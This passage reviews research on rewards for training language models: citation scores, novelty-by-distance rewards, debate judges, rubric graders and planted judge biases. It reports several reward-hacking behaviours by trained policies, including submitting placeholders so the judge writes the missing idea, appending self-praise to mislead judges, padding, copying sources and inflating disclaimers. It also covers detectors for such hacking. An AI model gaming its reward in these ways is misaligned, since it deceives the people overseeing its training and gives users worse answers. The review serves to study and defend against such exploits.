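- **Recall** is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they do not. A claim without a citation gets 1 if the judge thinks it needs none and 0 otherwise.
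- **Precision** is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. A claim without a citation gets 1.

The F1 of a claim is 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision), or zero if both are zero.

An invented paragraph on phone bans in schools makes three claims. The first is that test scores rose in one city after its schools banned phones, which the cited snippet fully supports. The second is that bans raise scores for pupils of every age, but the cited snippet covers only 16-year-olds. The third is that some schools enforce their bans more strictly than others. It has no citation, and the judge marked it as not needing one. The F1 values are 1, 0.67 and 1, which average 0.89. Both source labels are real, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 = 0.93.

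| Version of the paragraph | Average F1 | Format validity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Second claim cites a label that does not exist | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Three more obvious claims added, without citations | 0.94 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Second claim deleted | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Second claim replaced by a sentence copied from its source | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The reward discourages two faults, invented labels and claims that go further than their sources. A careful writer would limit the second claim to 16-year-olds, which would also earn 1.00. But deleting the claim or copying a sentence earns the same score, and adding obvious remarks raises the score a little. Because every claim counts the same, the reward doesn't measure whether a paragraph answers the question or avoids it.

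The formula can reward an irrelevant citation when citations are rare. A report of ten obvious claims with no citations scores 0.6. If the policy attaches an irrelevant snippet to one claim, that claim's F1 drops to 0, but format validity rises from 0 to 1 and the reward increases to 0.94.

Source quality doesn't affect the reward, so an anonymous web page and a large randomized trial count equally if their words support the claim. The judge works from snippets, which may leave out a qualification that appears elsewhere in the same article. It also can't account for studies the report omits, so a one-sided selection of accurately cited sources can earn the full reward. Nor does the reward depend on whether the claims together support the report's conclusion.

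Two smaller rewards are even easier to satisfy. One gives full marks for three searches, whatever the queries were. The other gives points for enclosing the answer in the right tags, including at least one citation and making at least one search.

Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying of retrieved text as an example of reward hacking, since it maximizes citation precision. They add rubric items that penalize it. They used the citation reward only for the first 650 steps of training. When they continued one run with and without that reward, the two branches performed about equally well. On a benchmark of scientific questions that includes citation quality, the model improved from 72.3 before reinforcement learning to 88.3 after it, which they credit to the rubric.

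This is one of the few direct tests of a single component in these reports, but its result applies narrowly. Before any reinforcement learning, the model had already learned to cite by imitating thousands of well-cited reports, most of them written by GPT-5. The citation reward might matter more for a model that had not. Such tests are rare partly because training takes so much compute, with the final run alone using 27,000 GPU hours.

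Other results in the same paper suggest that a score for how well citations support a system's claims can miss differences in correctness. The researchers and medical experts wrote 47 questions about genetic variants that cause disease. DR Tulu was competitive with much larger systems in how well its cited sources supported its claims, but the systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the facts that the experts considered correct. These systems differ in many ways besides their rewards, so we can't infer the effect of the citation reward from this comparison.

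### Distance from the literature

Developers often want research ideas to be novel, and a simple proxy for novelty is distance from existing papers. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a reward that uses this kind of proxy.

 In *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows*, the model trains on the very questions it has to answer, with no reference answers. A search retrieves four related papers for each idea. An embedding model then turns the idea and the papers into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. The novelty score is

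novelty score = 10 × (1 − average cosine similarity to the four papers), limited to between 0 and 10

The idea earns one point if this score exceeds 5, which means that the average similarity is below 0.5, and otherwise earns none. A second point rewards the required format. Some invented similarities show how the rule works:

| Idea | Similarity to the four papers | Average | Novelty score | Novelty reward |
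|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful improvement to a known method | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 3.0 | 0 |
| A copy of one paper that is unlike the other three | 1.0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 1 |
| A proposal on an unrelated subject | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 1 |

A good idea usually shares a problem, a vocabulary and some methods with earlier work, which bring it closer to the retrieved papers. An irrelevant idea shares none of these, and the reward has no term for answering the question, so a model can earn it by drifting off the subject. Unusual terminology may also work, because it can move the idea's vector without changing the proposal. The threshold limits the damage somewhat, since an idea gains nothing from extra distance once it passes.

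After training, an 8-billion-parameter model's average novelty score rose from 49.36 to 62.06. The paper illustrates the change with a question about predicting the three-dimensional structure of RNA. Before training, the model proposed combining a predicted map of contacts within the molecule with an existing energy function. Afterwards, it proposed a "dual-branch transformer", a "differentiable physics engine" and a module for estimating uncertainty. The researchers see this as a shift from assembling generic components to making more detailed and distinctive proposals.

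The new answer is still about RNA, so in this case the model did not earn its reward by changing the subject. But a reader cannot tell from the names of three components whether they would work together or predict structures any better. The benchmark in the same paper also rates ideas for effectiveness, detail and feasibility, and feasibility was a weak point of the models it tested. The researchers report only the gain in novelty for the trained model. They warn that optimizing novelty alone risks implausible ideas and recommend adding rewards for rigor or feasibility.

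### Similarity to a published idea

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. It starts from the observation that language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. A model extracts the research question, without any hint of the solution, from each of several thousand papers accepted at two leading machine learning conferences. The policy, a compressed 14-billion-parameter model, then proposes an idea to answer the question. A judge compares the proposal with the paper's own idea and gives a reward of 1 if the core method matches and 0 if not. The researchers removed papers from before the policy's training cutoff so that it could not recall them.

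They tried more than fifty prompts for the judge and found that the policy exploited them in many ways. Some of the ideas it wrote were excessively long, which gave them more chances to contain something that matched. Others were vague enough to be compatible with almost any paper, or were full of specific detail that had little to do with the question.

In the most striking exploit, the policy learned to submit a placeholder such as "... your answer here ..." instead of an idea. The judge's prompt contained the research question and the target paper's abstract. Because language models tend to continue the text they receive, the judge wrote the missing idea in its own reasoning, with the abstract to draw on. It then compared this idea with the abstract, found a close match and awarded a 1.

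The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, climbed sharply, and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. The algorithm partly explains the speed, because a single placeholder that scores 1 stands out strongly in a group of eight where the other attempts score 0. The researchers discovered the exploit by reading samples that had earned the full reward. A graph of the reward alone would have made the run look like a great success. They then changed the judge to stop the exploit.

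This case is convincing without a control, because a blank answer cannot be a good idea. In the earlier examples the policy made its text look better, but here it got the judge to supply the missing content. Any judge that sees a reference answer while it writes out its reasoning could have the same weakness.

Salimi and colleagues then built a judge from three copies of one model. Two analysts break the proposal and the target into their methodological parts and debate whether they match, and an evaluator reads the debate and decides. In a sample debate, one analyst first rejects an idea because it omits a theoretical guarantee and an application. The other replies that these are secondary to the method, and the first changes its verdict. To compare judges, the researchers used 177 cases that seven experts had labelled, including some exploits from earlier runs:

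| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, one call | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The final judge's precision (the share of rewarded ideas that experts also considered a match) was 100 percent, but its recall (the share of true matches it rewarded) was only 30 percent. The researchers accept this trade-off because a policy can learn to exploit false rewards, while missed rewards only slow its learning. Their choice fits the theoretical argument that errors among the highest-scoring texts do the most harm.

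The final judge's perfect precision is based on few cases. The published figures imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were true matches and that the judge rewarded about 17 of them. Even if all 17 verdicts are right, the true error rate could be as high as about 16 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The researchers also used the same 177 cases to choose among many prompts and designs, which favors whichever judge suits those cases. Because the set is fixed, it contains only exploits that earlier policies had already found, and a policy trained against the new judge may find others.

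Even a perfect judge of similarity would not measure novelty, because the policy earns its reward by rediscovering a published idea. The standard has some substance, since the idea is new to the model and its reviewers presumably thought it new and sound when they accepted it. But most research questions have many good answers. One of the paper's examples asks how to automate and accelerate the generation of research ideas. A policy that proposed a better method than the published one would get 0, the same as for nonsense. Over many questions, this favors the kind of proposal that machine learning conferences already accept. The researchers acknowledge that their reward may favor ideas that resemble well-known work over more original ones.

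Two rewards meant to produce novel research ideas could give the same idea opposite scores. A proposal that exactly matches its target paper earns 1 from the debating judge, but a distance-based reward is likely to give it 0 for novelty if the search retrieves that paper and others like it.

Human ratings offer some independent evidence. Doctoral students supplied 30 open research questions, and experts rated anonymous ideas from several systems on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model's ideas averaged 3.43 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the same model before training, and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.93. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, 3.13 against 3.29. However, the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and selected the one it rated most novel, to match the computing budgets of more elaborate systems. The researchers did not report giving the untrained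 model the same advantage.

A larger language model separately rated the trained model's ideas without this selection. Averaged over four training runs, the ratings on questions from one of the conferences rose from 3.77 to 4.14 for novelty and fell from 4.02 to 3.82 for feasibility. Training therefore seems to have changed the ideas in the direction the experts noticed, at least according to another language model's ratings. The experts never rated the trained model's unselected ideas, so it is unknown how much of their preference came from the training and how much from choosing among ten attempts.

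## Controlled experiments that compare the reward with independent judgments

Several research groups have run controlled comparisons, mainly on medical and scientific questions, which most reports of training runs lack. They train copies of one model on the same prompts, vary the reward or the judge, and score the answers with graders not used in training.

### Gains from training on rubrics

Some of the best evidence for rubric rewards comes from Gunjal and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in separate runs on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 scientific ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged each answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and that score was the reward. In some runs the judge saw the prompt's rubric, and in others it saw only the prompt and the answer. Models trained with the rubric scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench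 and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond than models trained without it. HealthBench consists of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of advanced science.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers. If training taught the model to write in ways that this judge overrates, the benchmark score would rise for the same reason as the reward, even though the physicians' criteria were new to the model. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because every question has a correct option. The gain there is much smaller, but it is good evidence that a rubric reward can improve more than an answer's appearance, at least where answers can be right or wrong.

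In those runs, the rubrics drew on reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues tested how much this matters in a smaller experiment on HealthBench. Training on marks given without a rubric led to a score of 23.9 percent, rubrics written without a reference answer to 32.0 percent, and rubrics written with one to 35.9 percent. So about two thirds of the gain remained without reference answers. But a model writing a medical rubric unaided can still draw on a lot of medical knowledge to list facts that a correct answer should contain, and it has no comparable list for whether utilitarianism is true.

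### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested whether such gains hold up under better graders. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 scientific ones. For each set of prompts, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, with otherwise identical settings. A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not count toward the reward.

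Before training, the weak judge's mistakes were mostly undeserved credit, which a policy can exploit. In science, measured against the panel's majority, it wrongly gave credit in 20 percent of its verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 4 percent.

To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of these that all three panel members reject:

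exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all new credits

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the criterion with weight 3, and two of them reject the one with weight 2. The exploitation rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent. The numerator includes only criteria that the whole panel rejects, so the rate probably understates the amount of undeserved credit.

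| Training judge | Prompts | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training with the weak judge improved the model at first. In medicine, the panel's score for the weak-judge run rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's own score kept rising. The run's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern, climbing from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200 and then falling to 27.7 percent. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9 percent and stayed close to that level. These curves resemble the ones Gao and colleagues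 found with reward models.

The exploitation rate covers only new credits, so a rate of 65 percent doesn't mean that most of the total reward was undeserved. The rate could also rise without the policy learning a new way to exploit the judge. Once answers stop improving, few new credits reflect real progress, and more of them come from borderline criteria on which the judge's verdict changes between checkpoints. The late declines in the panel and HealthBench scores are therefore better evidence of harm.

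Model size doesn't seem to explain the result. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. The larger models did get higher scores from the panel.

The case for trusting the panel is its agreement with medical and scientific experts, who marked answers to 200 prompts. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel members, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved.

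*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares a training judge with a stronger judge from another model family. The paper notes that a fixed bias in either judge shifts its scores by a constant, so it can't make the two judges' scores diverge during training. But the comparison can't reveal a weakness that both judges share.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave a new credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described each error in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

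| Error | Share of cases | Example from the study | Invented example from an essay on promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for at least three items with explanations, and the judge accepts a few examples without them | The criterion asks for an objection and the premise it denies, and the essay gives only the objection |
| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends something but never explains why it is necessary | The criterion asks why a promise to a dead friend still binds, and the essay says only that it does |
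| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer uses a related concept in place of the one required | The criterion asks for Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same rule, and the essay says that Kant valued duty |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Better judges therefore seem to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

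Treating unstated content as stated could be a particular problem in philosophy, where good readers often supply a missing premise to consider an argument in its strongest form. A judge that does this while scoring gives the policy credit for a premise the policy left out. Something similar happened in Salimi and colleagues' experiment, where the judge supplied the idea missing from a placeholder.

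### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

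gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric available are more probable when the policy is given the rubric. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 0.74 times as probable without the rubric. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric.

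In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak, which in the weak-judge runs was partway through training. The weak judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so someone monitoring only that reward would have had no reason to stop earlier.

The gap can help detect a bad judge, but it can't detect a bad rubric, because it measures how well the policy has learned to anticipate the rubric's requirements. If a rubric requires only an objection and a reply, the gap can shrink as the policy learns to add such a paragraph to every essay, whether or not the objection is any good.

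Another result from this work suggests that these rubrics largely reward knowing what to include. In medicine, before reinforcement learning, the panel gave the model 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The comparison overstates the value of knowing what to include, since many criteria also state the fact they ask for. Still, the model could already write most of the required content once it knew what that was.

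### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A policy can also earn a higher reward than it deserves when the judge applies the rubric correctly, if the rubric leaves out part of what makes an answer good. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model's answers with the final answers from the medical run that used the strong judge. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they rated the answers without it.

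| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same models did both comparisons, so a difference in grader ability can't explain the reversal. A stronger training judge helped but did not prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell about half as far with the strong judge as with the weak one. In science, it fell 0.31 points instead of 1.65, but the model trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without a rubric.

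Mahmoud and colleagues think the mix of criteria in the rubrics may explain this. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6 percent.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
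|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement of fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of some other fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Disclaimers improved the most, and they are probably the easiest to learn, because nearly the same sentence works in every medical answer. Specific facts carried almost half the weight but improved much less. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

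The lower rating for factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that the model knew less. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims, but nearly the same share of their claims were false. The rating instructions base the score on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two errors and a 3 for three or four. An answer twice as long can therefore score lower even if its claims are just as reliable. The lower rating is still reasonable because a patient who reads the longer answer meets more false claims, but it measures the effect on the reader more than the model's knowledge.

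The instructions also say that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. The gap was narrower on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The direction of the result seems fairly secure for medicine, but its size depends on the prompts and on what the judges count as quality.

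Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their reference panel consists of models and may share blind spots with the judges it checks. They trained only one model in each setup, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. They show only a correlation between presence-based criteria and the decline in quality, and they did not train on a rubric that gives more weight to avoiding errors.

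Gunjal and colleagues had earlier found that removing the "pitfall" criteria from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 percent, which might seem to count against this explanation. They suggest this is because models are bad at anticipating which errors matter. The wording of the criteria may also have contributed. Their instructions for medical rubrics tell the model to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A policy can avoid a "Does not mention" pitfall by adding a sentence, so some of these supposedly negative criteria also reward inclusion.

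### Repetitions with other models and judges

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this experiment in *Eat Your Precision* as the baseline for a new reward. They used the same model and medical prompts but a different training judge, and GPT-5.4 made the final comparisons. After training on an ordinary rubric reward, the model won only 3.1 percent of comparisons with its untrained version in medicine and 38.6 percent in science. Medical answers grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195. The model met more of the criteria that required including something (35.3 percent, up from 20.3) and fewer of those that required avoiding something (37.2 percent, down from 40.4). These results strongly support the earlier finding, although Ryu and colleagues reused the same rubric-free instructions for the comparisons and note that such win rates depend heavily on how the instructions are worded.

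*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses two of the limits by training each model three times and by using separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient. After rubric training, a model with 4 billion parameters covered more of HealthBench's detailed criteria (32.1 percent, up from 26.6), but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early; a retrained version lost about 20 points in the first 50 steps. When asked about a baby with a fever, one trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

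A model applied the physicians' criteria here too. On a separate set of answers that physicians had labelled, it agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 versus an average of 0.65).

The same paper provides some evidence about the cause. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from a harmless paraphrase. Training on this reward therefore favors adding names much more than preserving the main advice. The paper attributes the problem more to adding up separate criteria than to missing ones.

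The results differed greatly by subject. Two judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. The table gives the untrained model's share of wins, excluding ties.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | GPT-5.6-luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. In science, they disagreed almost completely about the same models. Removing the rubric does not make a judge neutral, and a study using only one of these judges could have reported a great success or a serious failure, depending on which one it used.

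Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one model with five different judges and found that the resulting scores varied substantially depending on the judge. Outside writing tasks, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports small gains from a rubric based on expert guidance. Two judges from other model families confirmed the gains without seeing the rubric, but they had a reference answer to compare with, which makes it much easier to notice when an answer only looks good.

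### Biases planted in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to say which one a policy has exploited or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting the biases themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, calculates the reward from two judges:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

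The first judge gives an ordinary rubric score, which the researchers treat as the measure of quality. The second judge gives a bonus of 1 if the answer has a planted feature and 0 otherwise. An answer with a rubric score of 0.5 and the feature earns 1.0, which is more than an answer that scores 0.8 without it.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of prompts, one about following instructions and one about medical advice. Each run had one planted feature. They marked the start of exploitation as the step when the bonus had clearly inflated the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

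| Planted feature | Start in instruction following | Start in medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | step 116 | step 91 |
| Friendly closing remarks | did not happen | step 68 |
| A fixed three-part layout | step 301 | did not happen |
| Praise for the answer itself | step 478 | step 460 |

When the policy exploited a feature depended on which answers already had it. For the first 60 steps of each exploited run, the researchers compared the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer with the odds in an unsuccessful one. The ratio was close to 1 for words and friendly closings, which the policy exploited early. It was 0.86 for the layout and between 0.5 and 0.6 for self-praise, which the policy exploited last. A plausible explanation is that ordinary training on the rubric reinforces whatever good answers contain, so a feature that accompanies them spreads even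 before the policy responds to the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

How quickly a feature spread after that point seems to depend on how easily the model can produce it. The layout was the only planted feature that spread slowly, and the model produced it only 66 percent of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the others. The size of the bonus hardly affected how quickly features spread, but it did affect when they started to spread. For words in medical advice, the start ranged from step 70 with a bonus of 1.0 to step 133 with a bonus of 0.3.

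The harm varied too. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, worse than the untrained model. Those trained with the bonuses for words and friendly closings scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they still improved a little but lost most of the gain seen without a planted bias.

Because the researchers knew when exploitation began, they could test ways of detecting it. Their detector is an AI agent that reads prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards from the training logs, but not the two judges' separate scores. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and searches for the point where that began. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from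 the layout, which spread so gradually that its starting point is debatable. Simpler monitors that examined 16 evenly spaced checkpoints missed three of the six cases.

The agent was better at determining when the change happened than what it was. In the run with friendly closings, for example, it wrongly identified the change as padding with comments about the answer. Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on runs where exploitation had occurred, so its rate of false alarms is unknown.

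These experiments give the clearest causal evidence that a biased judge can produce reward hacking. However, the bonus was half the maximum rubric score, and real biases may be weaker. The rubric score used to measure quality also came from a model. When two of the researchers checked it on answers from 24 training steps, their scores differed from the model's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

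### Applying these designs to philosophy

None of these experiments used philosophical essays, and the differences between subjects make it hard to predict the result for essays. They might follow the pattern in medicine, where training buried the important point under extra material, or the pattern in writing, where both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The writing result is ambiguous, because the judges may have recognized better prose or may share the training judge's tastes.

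A panel of stronger models would be harder to trust in philosophy than in medicine or science, where experts could check its verdicts against established knowledge. Philosophers could check whether the panel correctly recognizes that an essay denies a certain premise. They would disagree more often about whether the denial is convincing, which matters more, so the panel would be less reliable on that question.

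For a single comparison, philosophers could replace the panel. Comparing a trained model with its untrained version on 300 prompts means reading 600 essays. At half an hour each, that takes 300 hours, which is expensive but far less than the nearly 27,000 hours needed to grade a whole training run. The readers should not see the rubric or know which model wrote each essay. Their instructions would also need care, because asking them to penalize unnecessary length could decide the result in advance.

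Counting presence-based criteria would be less informative for a philosophical rubric than for a medical one. "Raises an objection" and "raises an objection that defeats the second premise" are both presence-based, but only the second requires the objection to succeed. A better count would separate criteria that a judge can mark by recognizing a type of passage from those for which the judge must follow the argument.

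The experiments with planted biases may be the easiest to adapt to philosophical essays. Researchers could add a bonus for phrases such as "one might object" and have philosophers rate whether the objections in later essays still bear on the argument. If the pattern in CHERRL holds, the model would exploit this bonus early, because good philosophical essays often contain such phrases and the model can produce them easily.

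## Experiments that change the reward to block surface gains

Planting a bias in a judge can show that a policy will exploit it. The opposite experiment changes an ordinary reward so that it no longer favors a surface feature, then trains the model again. If the feature was raising the score, the new run should produce less of it. If it was also displacing better work, independent graders should prefer the new texts. The experiment needs a matching run with the original reward and a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward, but few published experiments have both.

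### Criteria against self-praise and cut-off answers

The simplest intervention is to add a criterion against the specific fault. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model to follow complicated instructions. In early experiments, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the answer to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires its last sentence to be complete.

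Their reward is 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, which makes the added criteria a strong deterrent. Suppose the original rubric has eight criteria. An answer that praises itself but meets every other criterion gets 0. If the reward were the share of criteria met, the same answer would get 0.9. If the praise also won credit for a criterion the answer didn't meet, that gain would cancel the penalty.

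He and colleagues give examples from runs with and without the two criteria, but they don't count how often the fault occurs. One prompt asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained without the criteria followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, then revised a joke and repeated the whole set several times. The model trained with them wrote five jokes and stopped. The jokes are much the same, so the example shows less padding but no better writing. On the researchers' own benchmark, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 51.4 to 58.1 percent, as scored by a judge not used in training. That gain comes from the whole training method, and they don't report how much the two criteria contributed.

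### Rubrics that change during training

A policy may find a new exploit after developers write the rubric. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add criteria at every training step. The current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight answers to a prompt. A language model compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns these into weighted criteria. The researchers instruct it to write criteria that separate helpful answers from those that game the system. It then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria to add to the human-written ones. One such criterion rewards an answer for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration".

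The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model picks the trained model's answer over a reference model's, and a second version of the score adjusts for answer length. The GPQA-Diamond results come from training on scientific prompts.

| Reward | AlpacaEval wins | Wins adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
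|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| Same, plus a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 36.6% |
| Same, plus new criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| Same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the initial model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| Same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

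Human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but adjusting for length removes the entire gain. With the changing rubrics, 2 or 3 points of the roughly 25-point gain remain. The adjustment may also remove some credit for useful detail, but most of the apparent progress seems to have come from longer answers.

On GPQA-Diamond, where length can't inflate the scores, models trained with the changing rubrics scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than those trained with the human-written ones. That is only three or four of the test's 198 questions, so the difference could easily be chance. Training with criteria drawn from single answers led to lower scores on this test than no training, so adding more criteria is not enough by itself.

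Shao and colleagues also revise the rubrics for their research reports during training. A language model reads all the reports sampled for a question and the searches behind them. It writes positive criteria for strengths the rubric misses and negative criteria for faults such as copying. After scoring, a program discards every criterion on which all the reports received the same mark and keeps those whose marks vary most. *RARE* (2026) similarly replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between a policy's samples.

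Discarding these criteria loses no training signal under GRPO, because a mark that every report in a group shares doesn't affect the advantages. For the same reason, a penalty for copying works only while some of the sampled reports avoid it.

When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial rubrics, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. People wrote or checked the benchmark rubrics, but language models apply them. Both kinds of rubric training beat a run with random rewards, which was included as a control because some Qwen models improve even when the reward is meaningless. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the positive criteria, which add newly found facts to the rubric, so the benefit may come more from better information than from blocking exploits.

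### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* tries to weaken exploits without identifying them. At each training step, it removes a random share of a rubric's criteria, usually 30 or 50 percent, and computes the reward from the rest. It always keeps at least three. For example, a fixed opening summary that satisfies the "well-organized" criterion earns its reward only on the steps that keep that criterion.

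The same subset of criteria counts for every text in a group. Otherwise, two identical essays could receive different scores because different criteria counted for each.

The rubric for essays on promising has six criteria, so dropout at 50 percent keeps three. Essay B, the best of the four essays, loses points only because it mentions no philosopher. When that criterion is dropped, all four essays tie and don't affect the update. When it is kept, Essay B again gets an advantage of −1.73. Dropout therefore halves the average pressure against Essay B, but no subset of the criteria favors it, because no criterion tests whether the objection works.

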